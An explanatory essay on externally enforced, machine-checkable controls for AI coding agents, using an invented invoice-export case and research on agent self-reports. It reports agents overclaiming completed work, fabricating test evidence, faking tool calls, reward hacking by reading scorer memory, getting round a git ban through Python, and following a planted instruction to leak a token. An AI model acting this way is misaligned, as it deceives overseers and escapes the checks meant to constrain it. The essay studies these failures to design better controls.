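# Mechanical controls and agent self-report: what it means for a constraint on an AI coding agent to be externally enforced and machine-evaluable

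## What counts as a mechanical control

A mechanical control on an AI coding agent is a rule that software outside the agent checks and acts on, without asking the agent whether it complied. Examples include a firewall that drops connections to unknown servers and a code-hosting server that rejects a change until the tests pass. The alternative is to give the agent a written rule and rely on its own account of whether it followed it. Both approaches are common, often for the same rule, but they give quite different grounds for believing that the rule was followed.

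A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads files, edits code, runs commands, takes in the results and repeats until it stops and reports back. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, carries out the tool calls described in that text and returns the results. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it works for.

Principals mostly tell agents how to behave through a rules file, a text file in the code repository with a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. A rule in such a file is advisory, meaning that it takes effect only if the agent reads and follows it. Columbia University's DAPLab wrote in a January 2026 post about the coding agent Cline that such files "just add text". The post describes an agent that promised a backend and a frontend, did half of the work, and claimed to have followed its plan.

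One can learn whether an agent kept a rule by asking it or by checking the code, the network traffic or the merge record. The agent's answer is a self-report, a term that covers any statement by the agent about what it did, whether it complied, or why it acted. How often self-reports are true has to be measured, but a check does not depend on the agent's answer.

### Five rules for an invoice export

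Take an invented case. A company runs a billing service, and an engineer there asks a coding agent to add a monthly export. On the first of each month the service should collect the previous month's customer invoices, write them to a file and send the file to the company's accountants. Five rules in the rules file bear on the job:

1. Send data only to approved hosts.
2. Use the `Money` type for amounts.
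3. Build no SQL from strings.
4. Merge nothing without passing tests and another person's approval.
5. Do not expose customer data needlessly.

A host is a machine on the network, such as the accountants' upload server. `Money` is a type the company's programmers defined to keep an amount together with its currency, so that nobody adds euros to dollars as if both were ordinary numbers. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a program builds a query by joining pieces of text, anyone who controls one of the pieces can change the query. To merge a change is to add it to the shared main version of the code.

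The first four rules can become mechanical controls. An egress proxy, a server through which all outgoing traffic must pass, can block traffic to any host not on an approved list. A compiler can reject a plain number where the code requires `Money`. A lint rule, a pattern that a tool searches for in source code, can flag SQL assembled from strings. The code-hosting server can block a merge until a passing test run and an approval are recorded.

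The fifth rule cannot become a mechanical control as written. If the agent's export includes each customer's telephone number, whether that exposes data needlessly depends on what the accountants do with the file, which isn't recorded in the repository. The engineer could substitute a narrower rule that a program can check, such as requiring the export to contain six named columns and no others. But that would be a different rule, because an export could pass with a needless column among the six, or fail for including a seventh that the accountants turned out to need.

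People who build tools for converting rules files have found the same division. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a system that turns constraints from such files into executable Python checks. For architectural rules that take interpretation to apply, the system produces a rubric for a reviewer instead. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) proposes moving conventions from long rules files into linters, type checkers and validators that run before the code does. Commitments that the type system cannot express remain as prose next to the code they describe.

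### A working definition

"Mechanical control" has no standard definition. Related terms differ slightly in scope, including "hard guardrails" in the Protocol Institute's practitioner reference *Constitutional software* and "substrate conventions" in *Steerability via constraints*. The working definition here is a constraint that is both externally enforced and machine-evaluable. A constraint is externally enforced if the agent can neither change nor choose whether to run whatever carries out the check and its consequence. It is machine-evaluable if a program can decide from recorded data whether the constraint holds, with no judgement by the agent or a person.

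A constraint can be externally enforced without being machine-evaluable, and vice versa. The two properties should be kept separate because people use the word "enforce" loosely. For example, DAPLab's remedy for disobedient agents has three steps: propose, extract and enforce. The "enforce" step puts the relevant policies at the top of the prompt. A second remedy has the agent write a plan to a separate file and tick off each step after testing it. Both may well help, and the DAPLab post reports that they do. But the policies in the prompt are still advisory, and the ticks are still self-reports, since nothing outside the agent stops it from ticking a step it skipped.

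### External enforcement

More than fifty years ago, computer security researchers worked out what it takes to put a check beyond the reach of the party it constrains. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computer at the same time. Until then, the main defence had been to keep outsiders away from the machine, which does nothing against an authorised user who writes and runs his own programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, treated that user as the threat. A coding agent is in much the same position, since it has legitimate access and running arbitrary programs is its job.

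Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, to data or to a device against a list of authorised types of reference. One can picture the list as a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might access, and the privileges in the entry where they meet. For the invoice export, the agent's row would have "send" under the accountants' server and nothing under any other outside host.

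Anderson set three conditions for the hardware and software that implement the idea. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since otherwise its verdicts can't be trusted. It must always be invoked, and any programs that can run without it count as part of the security apparatus and must meet the other conditions themselves. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know whether it meets the first two conditions.

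His example of a failure shows how the conditions are connected. The HIS 635 computer had hardware that confined a user's program to its own area of memory. To perform input or output, however, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, which acted on the user's behalf, mostly with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism doesn't solve the problem, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. It also failed the tampering condition, since a number of penetration exercises against it had already succeeded.

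An egress proxy for the invoice agent can fail in the same ways. If the agent's tests run on a second machine with a direct internet connection, the proxy is not always invoked. If the list of approved hosts is in a file the agent can edit, the proxy is not tamper-proof. The third condition is harder to apply. Comparing a host name with a list takes a few lines of code, but a compiler's type checker can be large and intricate, and few teams could claim to have tested theirs in Anderson's sense. The working definition therefore requires only the first two conditions, and smallness affects only how much confidence to place in the result.

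In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, complete mediation, restates Anderson's "always invoked": "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." This covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. It also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. If the agent can use the engineer's login on the code-hosting server, the server cannot distinguish her approval of the export from one that the agent gave itself. Designers must also be cautious about reusing the results of earlier checks. A passing test run on Monday's version of the export does not show that the version the agent uploads on Tuesday would pass.

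Saltzer and Schroeder point out that permissions can change, so finding out whether a user can reach a file means checking whether he has access now, whether he can change the file's permissions, whether he can change who may change them, and so on. A lint rule can easily fail the second of these checks because its settings often sit in the repository, which the agent is there to edit.

*IACDM* (2026), a framework for AI-assisted software development, applies this line of thought to agents. It acknowledges that code review and quality sign-off are decades old, and identifies the novelty as a gate's "enforceability against the agent being gated". Among people, a gate is a social convention, and even the person it constrains may be able to waive it, rush it or declare it satisfied. Language models have a documented tendency to agree with what users show them, which makes them unreliable at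 upholding such a convention. The framework's implementation therefore puts the gate in a state machine outside the model.

### Machine-evaluability

The other test concerns the rule more than the machinery around it. A rule is machine-evaluable if someone can write it as a function that takes a recorded action or file and returns allow or deny. For the invoice export the functions look roughly like this:

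```
egress(host)         = allow if host is on the approved list; otherwise deny
types(source files)  = allow if every value fits its declared type; otherwise deny
sql(syntax tree)     = allow if no expression joins strings into a query; otherwise deny
merge(commit, log)   = allow if the log has passing tests for this commit
                       and an approver other than the author; otherwise deny
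```

The syntax tree (in full, abstract syntax tree) in the third line is what a parser builds from source code to show the code's grammatical structure. A lint rule usually searches this tree for its pattern.

Each control can evaluate only the inputs shown in brackets. The egress function takes a host name but not the contents of the transfer, so it returns the same answer for one invoice as for the whole customer database. (Some proxies also inspect contents, but that is a different function with more inputs.) The type check takes declared types, so an amount can have the type `Money` and still be wrong. The merge function checks that someone approved the change, but the log doesn't record whether the approver opened the file.

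A function like this returns an answer for every input, including those nobody foresaw, so its author has to choose a default. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults is to base decisions on permission rather than exclusion. They argue that an error in a list of permitted things tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, while an error in a list of forbidden things tends to let something through, possibly without anyone noticing. If the engineer forgets to add the accountants' new server to an allowlist, the export fails on the first of the month and she hears about it the same day.

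Some rules cannot be checked from a single request. To check "at most one export a month", for example, the function needs a stored count of earlier exports as a second input. However, even a monitor with a complete history cannot enforce every possible rule.

No function can yet check the fifth rule, because testing for "needlessly" requires a statement of what the accountants need, and nobody has written one. Without that statement, more memory, faster hardware or a cleverer algorithm would make no difference.

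### The two tests crossed

Each test can come out either way, which gives four combinations.

| | Machine-evaluable | Not machine-evaluable |
|---|---|---|
| **Externally enforced** | An egress allowlist: the proxy compares each host with a list and drops the rest | A human reviewer who judges whether the export code is clear, on a server that blocks the merge until she approves |
| **Not externally enforced** | A linter that the agent runs when it chooses, and whose result it reports | The agent's sentence "I followed the guidelines" |

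Only the top left cell holds mechanical controls. The linter in the bottom left may be the same program that would serve as a control for the SQL rule, but it differs in who starts it and what happens to the output. The agent might skip it, run it on two files out of five, or run it on everything and then misreport the result. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly left features that only prevent mistakes out of their definition of protection. They thought such features were useful, but that it would be wrong to claim that a system equipped only with them provides any security.

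The table is not a ranking. The reviewer in the top right cell is slow, and a second reviewer might disagree with her, but she could look at the telephone numbers in the export and ask what they are for, which none of the four functions above could do. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which makes room for human judgement about whether the access is needed.

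The fourth rule of the invoice example spans the top row. The server can enforce the machine-evaluable part, which is that an approval exists and came from an account other than the author's. The judgement behind the approval is the reviewer's. A mechanical control can therefore guarantee that a human judgement was recorded, but not its quality.

### Borderline cases

Of the arrangements that do not fit neatly in a cell, the most contested is probably a second language model that reads the agent's work and returns a verdict. If the harness calls this judge on every change, and the agent can neither skip the call nor alter the judge's instructions, then the verdict is externally enforced. It fits better in the top right cell, beside the human reviewer, because although a program returns allow or deny, no stated condition connects the input to the verdict. An engineer cannot work out beforehand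 which exports a judge instructed to "reject needless exposure of customer data" will reject, or analyse and test the judge completely, as Anderson requires. The judge also reads text that the agent wrote, which gives the agent a channel to the judge. The wrapper around the judge, "no merge without a favourable verdict", can still be mechanical, in the same way as the approval requirement.

Current designs combine such judges with plain controls. *Steerability via constraints* runs its agent in a virtual machine behind two proxies. The first limits outgoing traffic to a short list of trusted domains, which is a mechanical control in the full sense. The second intercepts every call to the model and passes prompts and responses through a detector for injected instructions. This detector is as external as the allowlist, but its verdict is a classifier's estimate. *Concepts for Securing Agentic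 AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) describes using AI agents to check coding agents as promising because it requires no human effort, but cites research that found the checking agent is itself open to attack.

The timing of a model's judgement matters. The checks in *ContextCov* run as ordinary Python with no calls to a language model, and developers can read, edit or disable each one before it takes effect. Even if a language model wrote such a check, it made its judgement once, before the check went into use, and produced a function that people can inspect. A model acting as judge makes a new judgement on every change.

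A harness hook is a script that the harness runs at a fixed moment, such as before each tool call, and that can often block the next action. Hooks are now common. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) reports that OpenHands hooks can block tool use, stop the agent from declaring a task complete, and require tests or linting. GitHub Copilot hooks can approve or deny tool execution and start a scan for secrets, while Cursor and Windsurf offer hooks around commands, file access and prompts. Because the harness runs the hook, the agent can't choose whether it runs. The agent may still be able to edit the hook if the script or its settings are in a directory the agent can write to.

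A hook may also cover only one of the ways an agent can do something. The Terok paper relays reports that when a rule banned the `git` command, agents used a Python script to call the same functions through git's programming interface. A hook that searches shell commands for the word `git` would miss this, because the shell command only runs Python. Such a hook checks every use of the `git` command but hardly limits the agent's access to git's functions. A hook can therefore be a mechanical control over some things, such as which tools the agent calls, but fall well short of that for others.

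The last borderline case is a check that only warns. Suppose the code-hosting server runs the SQL lint rule on every upload and prints a message when it finds a violation, but lets the change through. The rule is machine-evaluable, and the agent cannot skip or alter the check. But the definition also requires a consequence, so a bare warning is not a mechanical control. It may still be useful evidence. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss mechanisms that reliably record a breach instead of preventing it, and compare them to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy cabinet, where a thief gets in but the next legitimate user sees the damage. They add that computer systems rarely take this approach because a clever attacker can undo logical damage and erase the records of tampering.

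### Regimentation, sanctions and law-governed interaction

Research on multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous programs interact, has long distinguished between making a violation impossible and responding to one. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) credits the technical form of this distinction to Jones and Sergot. Under regimentation, agents are unable to violate a constraint, whereas under regulation they could violate it but choose not to. The paper remarks that a regimented constraint seems less like a norm and more like a physical law. In its banking example, software can make it impossible to overdraw an account, because the account exists inside the software, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than he has.

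Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, use "enforcement" for the second approach, in which someone detects and punishes violations. The working definition of "externally enforced" above is broader and covers both blocking an act and responding to it afterwards.

Some norms cannot be regimented, such as Grossi and colleagues' example of a rule that borrowers return library books within two weeks. When a norm can be regimented, doing so makes the system more predictable but less flexible and less efficient. Grossi and colleagues think most people prefer enforcement by sanction, as long as the legal system is reliable, because rule-makers are fallible and legislate under uncertainty.

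They also describe a method in between, which lets the act happen, checks it later, and undoes it if it broke the rule. For example, if a norm forbids rolling a six, the only way to rule sixes out beforehand is to forbid throwing the die. With a delayed check, players may throw, and the system takes back any six.

Most controls on code resemble this delayed check more than strict regimentation. Nothing prevents the invoice agent from building SQL from strings in its own working copy. The lint rule takes effect when the agent tries to merge, and a rejected change does little harm because nobody else has built on it yet. But a check on outgoing data has to run before the data is sent, because the agent can't take invoices back once they reach a stranger's server.

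It is unclear what a sanction could mean for a coding agent. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, observes that sanctions work only to the extent that agents value what the institution controls, whereas a command that a verifier blocks does not execute. The verifier in this case is a digital model of a building, which can also be wrong, and Ghoroghi claims only that an imperfect check between decision and action is categorically different from no check.

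Figures from robotics give some idea of how imperfect mechanical controls are. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) moved all control over a simulated robot's actions into a separate layer, with gates before each action and a recovery component for violations during it. Over 1,000 randomised trials, the layer intercepted 96.2 percent of unauthorised actions. Designs that filter actions beforehand did equally well on that measure, but they detected none of the violations that arose after an action had begun, while the new layer detected 61.3 percent. Percentages from simulated robots do not transfer to code, but the gap between the designs is still instructive, because a check that runs only at the start cannot respond to a later change.

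The closest ancestor of today's controls on agents is law-governed interaction, which Minsky and Ungureanu, in *Law-Governed Interaction*, presented in 2000. Their setting was a network of programs that different organisations had built and that had little reason to trust one another. Each agent *x* gets a controller, a separate and trusted process between the agent and the network, which stores a control state *CS*ₓ that the agent cannot reach. The law *L* is a function:

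*L*(event, *CS*ₓ) = ruling

The ruling is a list of operations that the controller then carries out, such as forwarding a message or updating the state. If the ruling is empty, the event has no effect.

Their running example is a database with a query budget. Each query a client sends goes first to that client's controller. If the budget in the control state is above zero, the controller subtracts one and forwards the query. If the budget is zero, the ruling is empty and the controller does not forward the query. The same structure can enforce "at most one export a month" if the control state holds a count of exports sent this month instead of a query budget.

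Laws can also set deadlines. In a refined version of the example, a client that makes no query for ten seconds loses its unused budget, which the controller itself sends back. This avoids the library-book problem when the thing owed is inside the system, because the controller can return a budget or delete an old export file without the agent's cooperation.

Minsky and Ungureanu assume nothing about how the agents work inside and treat them purely as sources and targets of messages. That makes the scheme suitable for language models, whose inner workings are hard to interpret. They also point out that nobody forces an agent to send messages under the law, but the database accepts no others. A protected main branch constrains a coding agent in the same way, since the agent can write any code but has only one way to get it merged.

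Their paper separates inadvertent violations, which come from bugs or ignorance of the law, from malicious ones, and deals mainly with the first. They write that guarding against malicious violations also requires certifying the controllers and the machines they run on, and having the controllers sign their messages. Coding agents raise concerns of both kinds. An agent that loses track of the `Money` rule in a long session resembles a program with a bug. An agent that follows instructions an attacker planted in a web page is closer to a malicious user, whether or not it has intentions.

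### What a compromised agent could still do

The Protocol Institute designs only for the second worry. Its test for a hard guardrail is whether a fully compromised agent, one actively trying to do the dangerous thing, could still do it. A guardrail that depends on the model's good behaviour counts as a suggestion. The Institute also sets a condition similar to Anderson's, that the policy must lie outside anything the agent can write to, and it dismisses any approval an agent can obtain by talking to itself as theatre.

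The test is hard for the invoice rules to pass, and the result depends on how the danger is described. A proxy that all outbound traffic must use passes if the danger is a connection to an unapproved host. It does less well if the danger is a leak of customer data, because a compromised agent could send the entire customer table to the accountants, who are on the allowlist. The Institute concedes that the allowlist limits where data can go, not what the agent does at approved destinations.

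The checks on code are weaker against a hostile agent, which can wrap a wrong amount in a valid `Money` value or write its SQL in a form that the lint pattern does not cover. The merge rule stops the agent from merging alone, but the agent can still mislead the colleague who approves the merge. The weakness of code checks is probably why the Institute's seven cases, which range from sandboxes and short-lived credentials to multi-signature wallets, include no check on the content of source code.

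The working definition is less strict than the Institute's test. It requires only that the agent be unable to skip or alter the check, even if the agent could pass the check and still do harm. A definition based on the Institute's test would include the proxy but exclude the type check and the lint rule, although both catch mistakes by an agent that is not trying to evade anything. Under the wider definition, a mechanical control may not withstand an adversarial agent, so anyone relying on a particular control still has to ask which kind of agent it must withstand.

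## What an agent's own report can and cannot establish

When the invoice agent stops, the engineer can look in four places to learn what it did. Its final message might read "Monthly export added, all tests pass." Its visible reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text the model generated before that message, and many tools display it. The agent may also have recorded evidence, for example by marking "export tested" as passed on a checklist. The harness keeps a log of the tool calls it carried out and the results it returned.

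The harness log is the only one of the four records that is not self-report, though people call all of them the agent's account. The model writes the message, the reasoning and the checklist entry, and it can write them whether or not what they describe happened. The harness adds a line to its log when a tool call goes through it.

This only holds if the agent cannot tamper with the log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, and METR found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Even an accurate log can't show whether the tests covered refunds, only that the test command ran and printed "passed".

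### True statements about the wrong tests

An agent's report can be accurate in every sentence and still give the reader a false belief about the work. Dhuri (2026) found this in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, which asks whether a rules file acts as a control on coding agents or only as advice. Dhuri deposited the hypotheses, the rules for reaching a verdict and the analysis code the day before the first run, so that the results could not influence the choice of analysis.

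Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model worked on small web applications that Dhuri had written for payments, claims, scheduling and access control. Claude Code worked through all twenty and the other three through about twelve each. Every task had three steps, and the agents did each one under three conditions: with no rules file, with a 278-word rules file, and with a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rule. Dhuri wrote tests from the task descriptions beforehand and kept them where the agents could not read them. The vendors' permission prompts, which normally require a person's approval before a risky action, were off.

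For three of the agents, the rules file changed the share of hidden tests passed at the final step by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex CLI fell from 99.0 percent without the file to 67.7 percent with it, although it passed every hidden test under the neutral file. A conflict between two rules, which Dhuri had not planned, caused the drop. One rule required agents to implement exactly what each task specified. The other required any operation a caller might retry to demand an idempotency key, a code the caller attaches so that an accidental repeat of the request takes effect only once. Codex CLI demanded the key even in operations where the task had not specified one. The hidden tests never sent a key, so they failed.

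Codex CLI's own tests passed in all 36 steps it worked through under the rules file, and it reported this in each final message. In 11 of those steps it also said that the task was complete, although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. In one of the 11, it reported 17 passing tests, but the code passed only one of three hidden tests. Codex CLI reported its own test results accurately, but in these 11 steps a reader who inferred from them that the task was complete would have been wrong.

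The invoice export could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the agent takes "the previous month" to mean the last thirty days and writes its tests to match. The tests then pass, the agent's report is accurate, and the accountants receive the wrong invoices. The harness log would not reveal the mistake, because the tests did run. In Dhuri's study, the two agents whose tool calls the software could parse ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps.

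Whether Codex CLI made a mistake is debatable. The rules file also told agents to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement, and Dhuri calls the agent's reading defensible from the text. The hidden tests reflect Dhuri's reading of the tasks. Dhuri uses "over-claim" to mean only that an agent claimed completion while under half of the hidden tests passed, not that it lied. The 11 steps come from just four applications, in which later steps build on the first, and each combination of agent, application and condition entered the analysis once. So the study shows that this can happen but gives little idea of how often.

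A check that runs outside the agent can still be wrong. Dhuri's automated code checkers did worse than the agents' reports in one respect. They flagged 31 suspected bugs in the finished code, and all 31 turned out to be false alarms when Dhuri read them without knowing which condition they came from. That left no bugs for the rules file to prevent.

### Reports and logs at a boundary

Three of the agents also faced four temptations, each in five further applications. In the first, a server refused a request that an older route, marked "do not use", would have accepted. In the second, a credential had expired, and a more powerful one was in a file the task did not need, beside instructions for a destructive command. In the third, the agent had to read material that included an instruction to send its access token to another address. In the fourth, a file recommended an invented software package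 for a job the standard library could do.

For the three temptations that involved network requests, Dhuri put a gate between the agent and a mock service. The gate did not use a model. It compared each request with a fixed list of forbidden ones, blocked any match, and wrote its decision to a log.

With the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps, three times without the rules file and twice with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode with DeepSeek, and the gate blocked all 11 requests involved. With the neutral file and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. These figures can't be read as a before-and-after comparison, because the 60 runs include the package temptation, which never had a gate, and they count completed crossings, whereas the 90 steps count attempts.

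Dhuri planned a better comparison, running the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without the gate, but an error in the run script applied the gate to every such run at the network boundaries. The study therefore cannot show whether a rules file makes agents less likely to cross a boundary when nothing stops them. Each boundary also had only 15 runs per condition, fewer than the 20 that the registration required for a verdict. One person wrote the rules file, the applications and the tests, and also scored every message, in some cases after seeing which condition it came from.

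The agents' messages about these runs were often informative. At the refused route, the agents stopped and reported the refusal in 44 of 45 runs. In nine runs, OpenCode used the credential it had found and the request reached the service. It mentioned this in its final message in six of them. In another run, it followed the planted instruction and sent its token, then disclosed this in its final message and added that the destination was a local service. The disclosure was accurate and would help a company respond, but it came after the token had been sent.

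Messages in free prose are also hard for software to act on. In 28 final messages from the credential test, an agent asked a person to confirm before any destructive action, but the text patterns in Dhuri's harness matched only seven of them. Dhuri found most of the rest in a second reading.

### How often completion claims are false

Codex CLI did the work it described but misjudged what the task required. Other 2026 studies count cases of a simpler failure, where an agent claims work it did not do.

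Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models five large review jobs, one of them a security audit of a billing service. All the files fitted in each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. The researchers counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's tools. Even by this measure, agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. Agents claimed a complete review in 52.8 percent of these incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5 percent, and admitted it in the rest, so about four in five reports were misleading. The misleading share ranged from 59.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

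The unread files mattered because the researchers had planted defects in the material. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the defects, while runs that covered every file missed 32.4 percent. Runs that admitted a gap missed 76.8 percent, but their readers would have known to look again. These rates apply to demanding reviews, not to coding in general. The researchers built the scenarios to require thorough reading, mostly by trial against Claude Opus, because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour.

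The best figure for how often agents misreport everyday work comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and agents and compared the claims with the preceding records. In 162 reports, or 37.24 percent, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported.

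Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3 percent overstated the success of the task, often alongside real achievements. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the main repository, and the pull request it was meant to update drew on a contributor's separate copy. Another reported a deployment as healthy based on a check of the previous version. Resolving a challenged claim was quick, taking a median of three further user turns and under six minutes of recorded agent time, but these figures cover only errors that somebody noticed.

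Asking the agent to check again may only produce a second self-report. In one case from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, a developer asked an agent to re-verify a task item by item. The agent replied that it had reviewed everything, all 10 items were in place and the feature worked end to end. The developer then tried it and got an error about a missing database column. According to Smyth and colleagues, inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58 percent of the misalignment episodes in that dataset.

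### Evidence that the agent files itself

An entry that an agent writes in a compliance record is no more reliable than its chat messages, even though it looks more official. *Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) describes a system that keeps a project's requirements, design and test evidence in one structured file and checks every proposed change to that file before saving it. Claude, Gemini and Codex models built most of the system while working under its rules. During this work, an agent filed evidence for features it had never tested. It named "governance-audit" as the witness, meaning the source that is supposed to confirm a result, and set the status to "passed". The paper lists 78 incidents of fabricated evidence but gives no total from which to calculate a rate.

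Gorinevski responded with three changes:

- The system rejects evidence unless the witness is on a list of registered sources, such as the automated test pipeline or a human review.
- The server computes a hash of the test files, a short fingerprint of their contents, and attaches it to the evidence, so the agent never handles it.
- A single command runs the tests, computes the hash and files the result together.

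The list of witnesses would be weak by itself, since an agent could type a registered name. The combined command matters more because the server writes the record instead of the agent, which makes the record closer to a harness log than to a self-report. By contrast, when an agent gives itself approval through the engineer's login, that approval is a self-report that appears to come from the engineer.

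The new arrangement still assumes, as Gorinevski states, that nobody has compromised the core program, that the software running the tests reports the results accurately, and that the people who write the rules are trustworthy. All the deployments were inside one organisation, and Gorinevski has a patent application on part of the design, so independent replication would be useful. None of the three changes ensures that the tests check the right thing, since the hash only identifies the test files. Codex CLI's passing tests in Dhuri's study would therefore have earned a valid entry.

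Another agent on the same project kept skipping the required checks before a chip-design step, and each failed run cost $100 to $150. The agent's explanation was "I optimize for speed over correctness." Gorinevski takes this as a fair account of what went wrong, and it may be right, but a log can establish only that the agent skipped the checks. The explanation is text the model generated about itself, so it needs separate evidence.

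### Can an agent say why it acted?

The evidence on how far an agent's own report can be trusted is mixed. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests in which OpenAI's o3 model cheated on programming tasks. In one, o3 had to write fast numerical code. Its program instead searched the scoring software's memory for the answer already computed there, and switched off part of the timing so that it appeared to run almost instantly. When METR then asked o3 whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten.

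That self-report is accurate, and an engineer who had asked for it would have learnt something important. On some other tasks, however, the same model reliably answered that its cheating was what the user intended. An engineer who has only the answer can't tell which kind of task it came from. The model also cheated even when it apparently knew the user didn't want it to. On one task where METR tried several wordings, telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect, and it still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with real research.

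One might hope to do better by reading the reasoning instead of asking afterwards. The usual way to test whether reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually drove the answer, is to plant a hint. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, asks it again with a misleading hint in the prompt, and looks at the cases where the answer switches to match the hint. Since only the hint changed, it must have influenced the answer, and faithful reasoning should mention it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) puts the requirement as a path:

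*P* → *C* → *A*

Here *P* is the prompt, *C* the chain of thought and *A* the answer. The reasoning must be both sufficient to determine the answer and necessary for it. Otherwise the model may have produced *A* directly from *P* and written a plausible justification separately.

Models differ widely on this test. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Young (2026) reports those figures in *Lie to Me* and ran a similar test on twelve open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Rates also varied by kind of hint and were lowest, at 35.5 percent, for hints that appealed to consistency.

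Young also searched for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the visible answers. Young concludes that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. The keyword count alone can't establish that, since a model may mention a hint without treating it as the reason for its answer. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), therefore defines acknowledgement and faithfulness separately. Faithfulness is also hard to measure. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the resulting faithfulness rates spanned 12.9 percentage points. Still, the gap between reasoning and answers is large enough to suggest that a final message is poor evidence of what influenced the work.

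It is unclear how far this applies to coding. A model can answer a four-option multiple-choice question without writing out any reasoning, but a long programming task may force it to write its reasoning down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it for the task, but it also cites later work on "performative" reasoning that continues long after the model has settled on its answer.

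METR's experience with o3 suggests that a model's private reasoning can reveal cheating. METR built a classifier to detect cheating, and OpenAI ran it on o3's private reasoning for a subset of 2,752 past queries, then returned the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random ones. METR read the flagged cases and confirmed that they contained reasoning about how to cheat. A plan to cheat that appears in the reasoning is therefore strong evidence of misconduct, but clean reasoning is weaker evidence of good conduct, and could become weaker still. METR warns that if developers penalise models whenever a monitor catches them, the models may learn to cheat in ways the monitor cannot detect, or to leave the plan out of their reasoning.

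### Training models to admit failure

Agents may overclaim because training rewarded it. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. If a grader cannot tell whether the agent did the work, a confident claim of completion will score at least as well as an admission that part of it is missing, and over many rounds of training the model learns to make the claim.

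OpenAI's remedy was to train the model on impossible tasks and reward it for admitting failure. Impossible tasks are useful for grading honesty because any report of success must be false.

Results from later models are not encouraging. In the file-review experiment, the three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after this intervention, claimed a complete review in 48.4 percent of their incomplete runs and were misleading in 93.6 percent. This isn't a direct test of the training, because Smyth and colleagues had no version of the models without it to compare, and their tasks were tedious rather than impossible. The models might have done worse without the training, but even with it they did not reliably admit that they had left files unopened.

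Any such training has to reward disclosure as well as penalise false statements. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in only 9.8 percent of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of the twelve models, but in another 65.9 percent it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. A grader that checked only for false statements would have scored it well. Smyth and colleagues recommend comparing the final report with trustworthy evidence from the full record of the agent's actions, which would expose omissions too.

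Better training is worth pursuing because a report can contain things that no check looks for. The invoice agent might write that it treated refunds as negative invoices, that it was unsure which time zone decides when a month ends, or that it did not try the upload because it had no password for the accountants' server. The engineer needs to know all of this, and none of the four checks on the invoice export would return it. Even the misleading reports in Dhuri's study contained the clue to what had gone wrong. In their messages, the agents wrote that requests now required an idempotency key, sometimes citing the repository's rules as the reason. A reader who knew the task could have spotted the problem there sooner than in the code.

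### When a report is useful evidence

An agent's report is useful evidence when someone can check it and a false report would be penalized. If the agent reports that "the tests pass on the version I uploaded", the server can check by running the tests itself. Nobody can check "I handled customer data with care", because no record would show whether the agent did.

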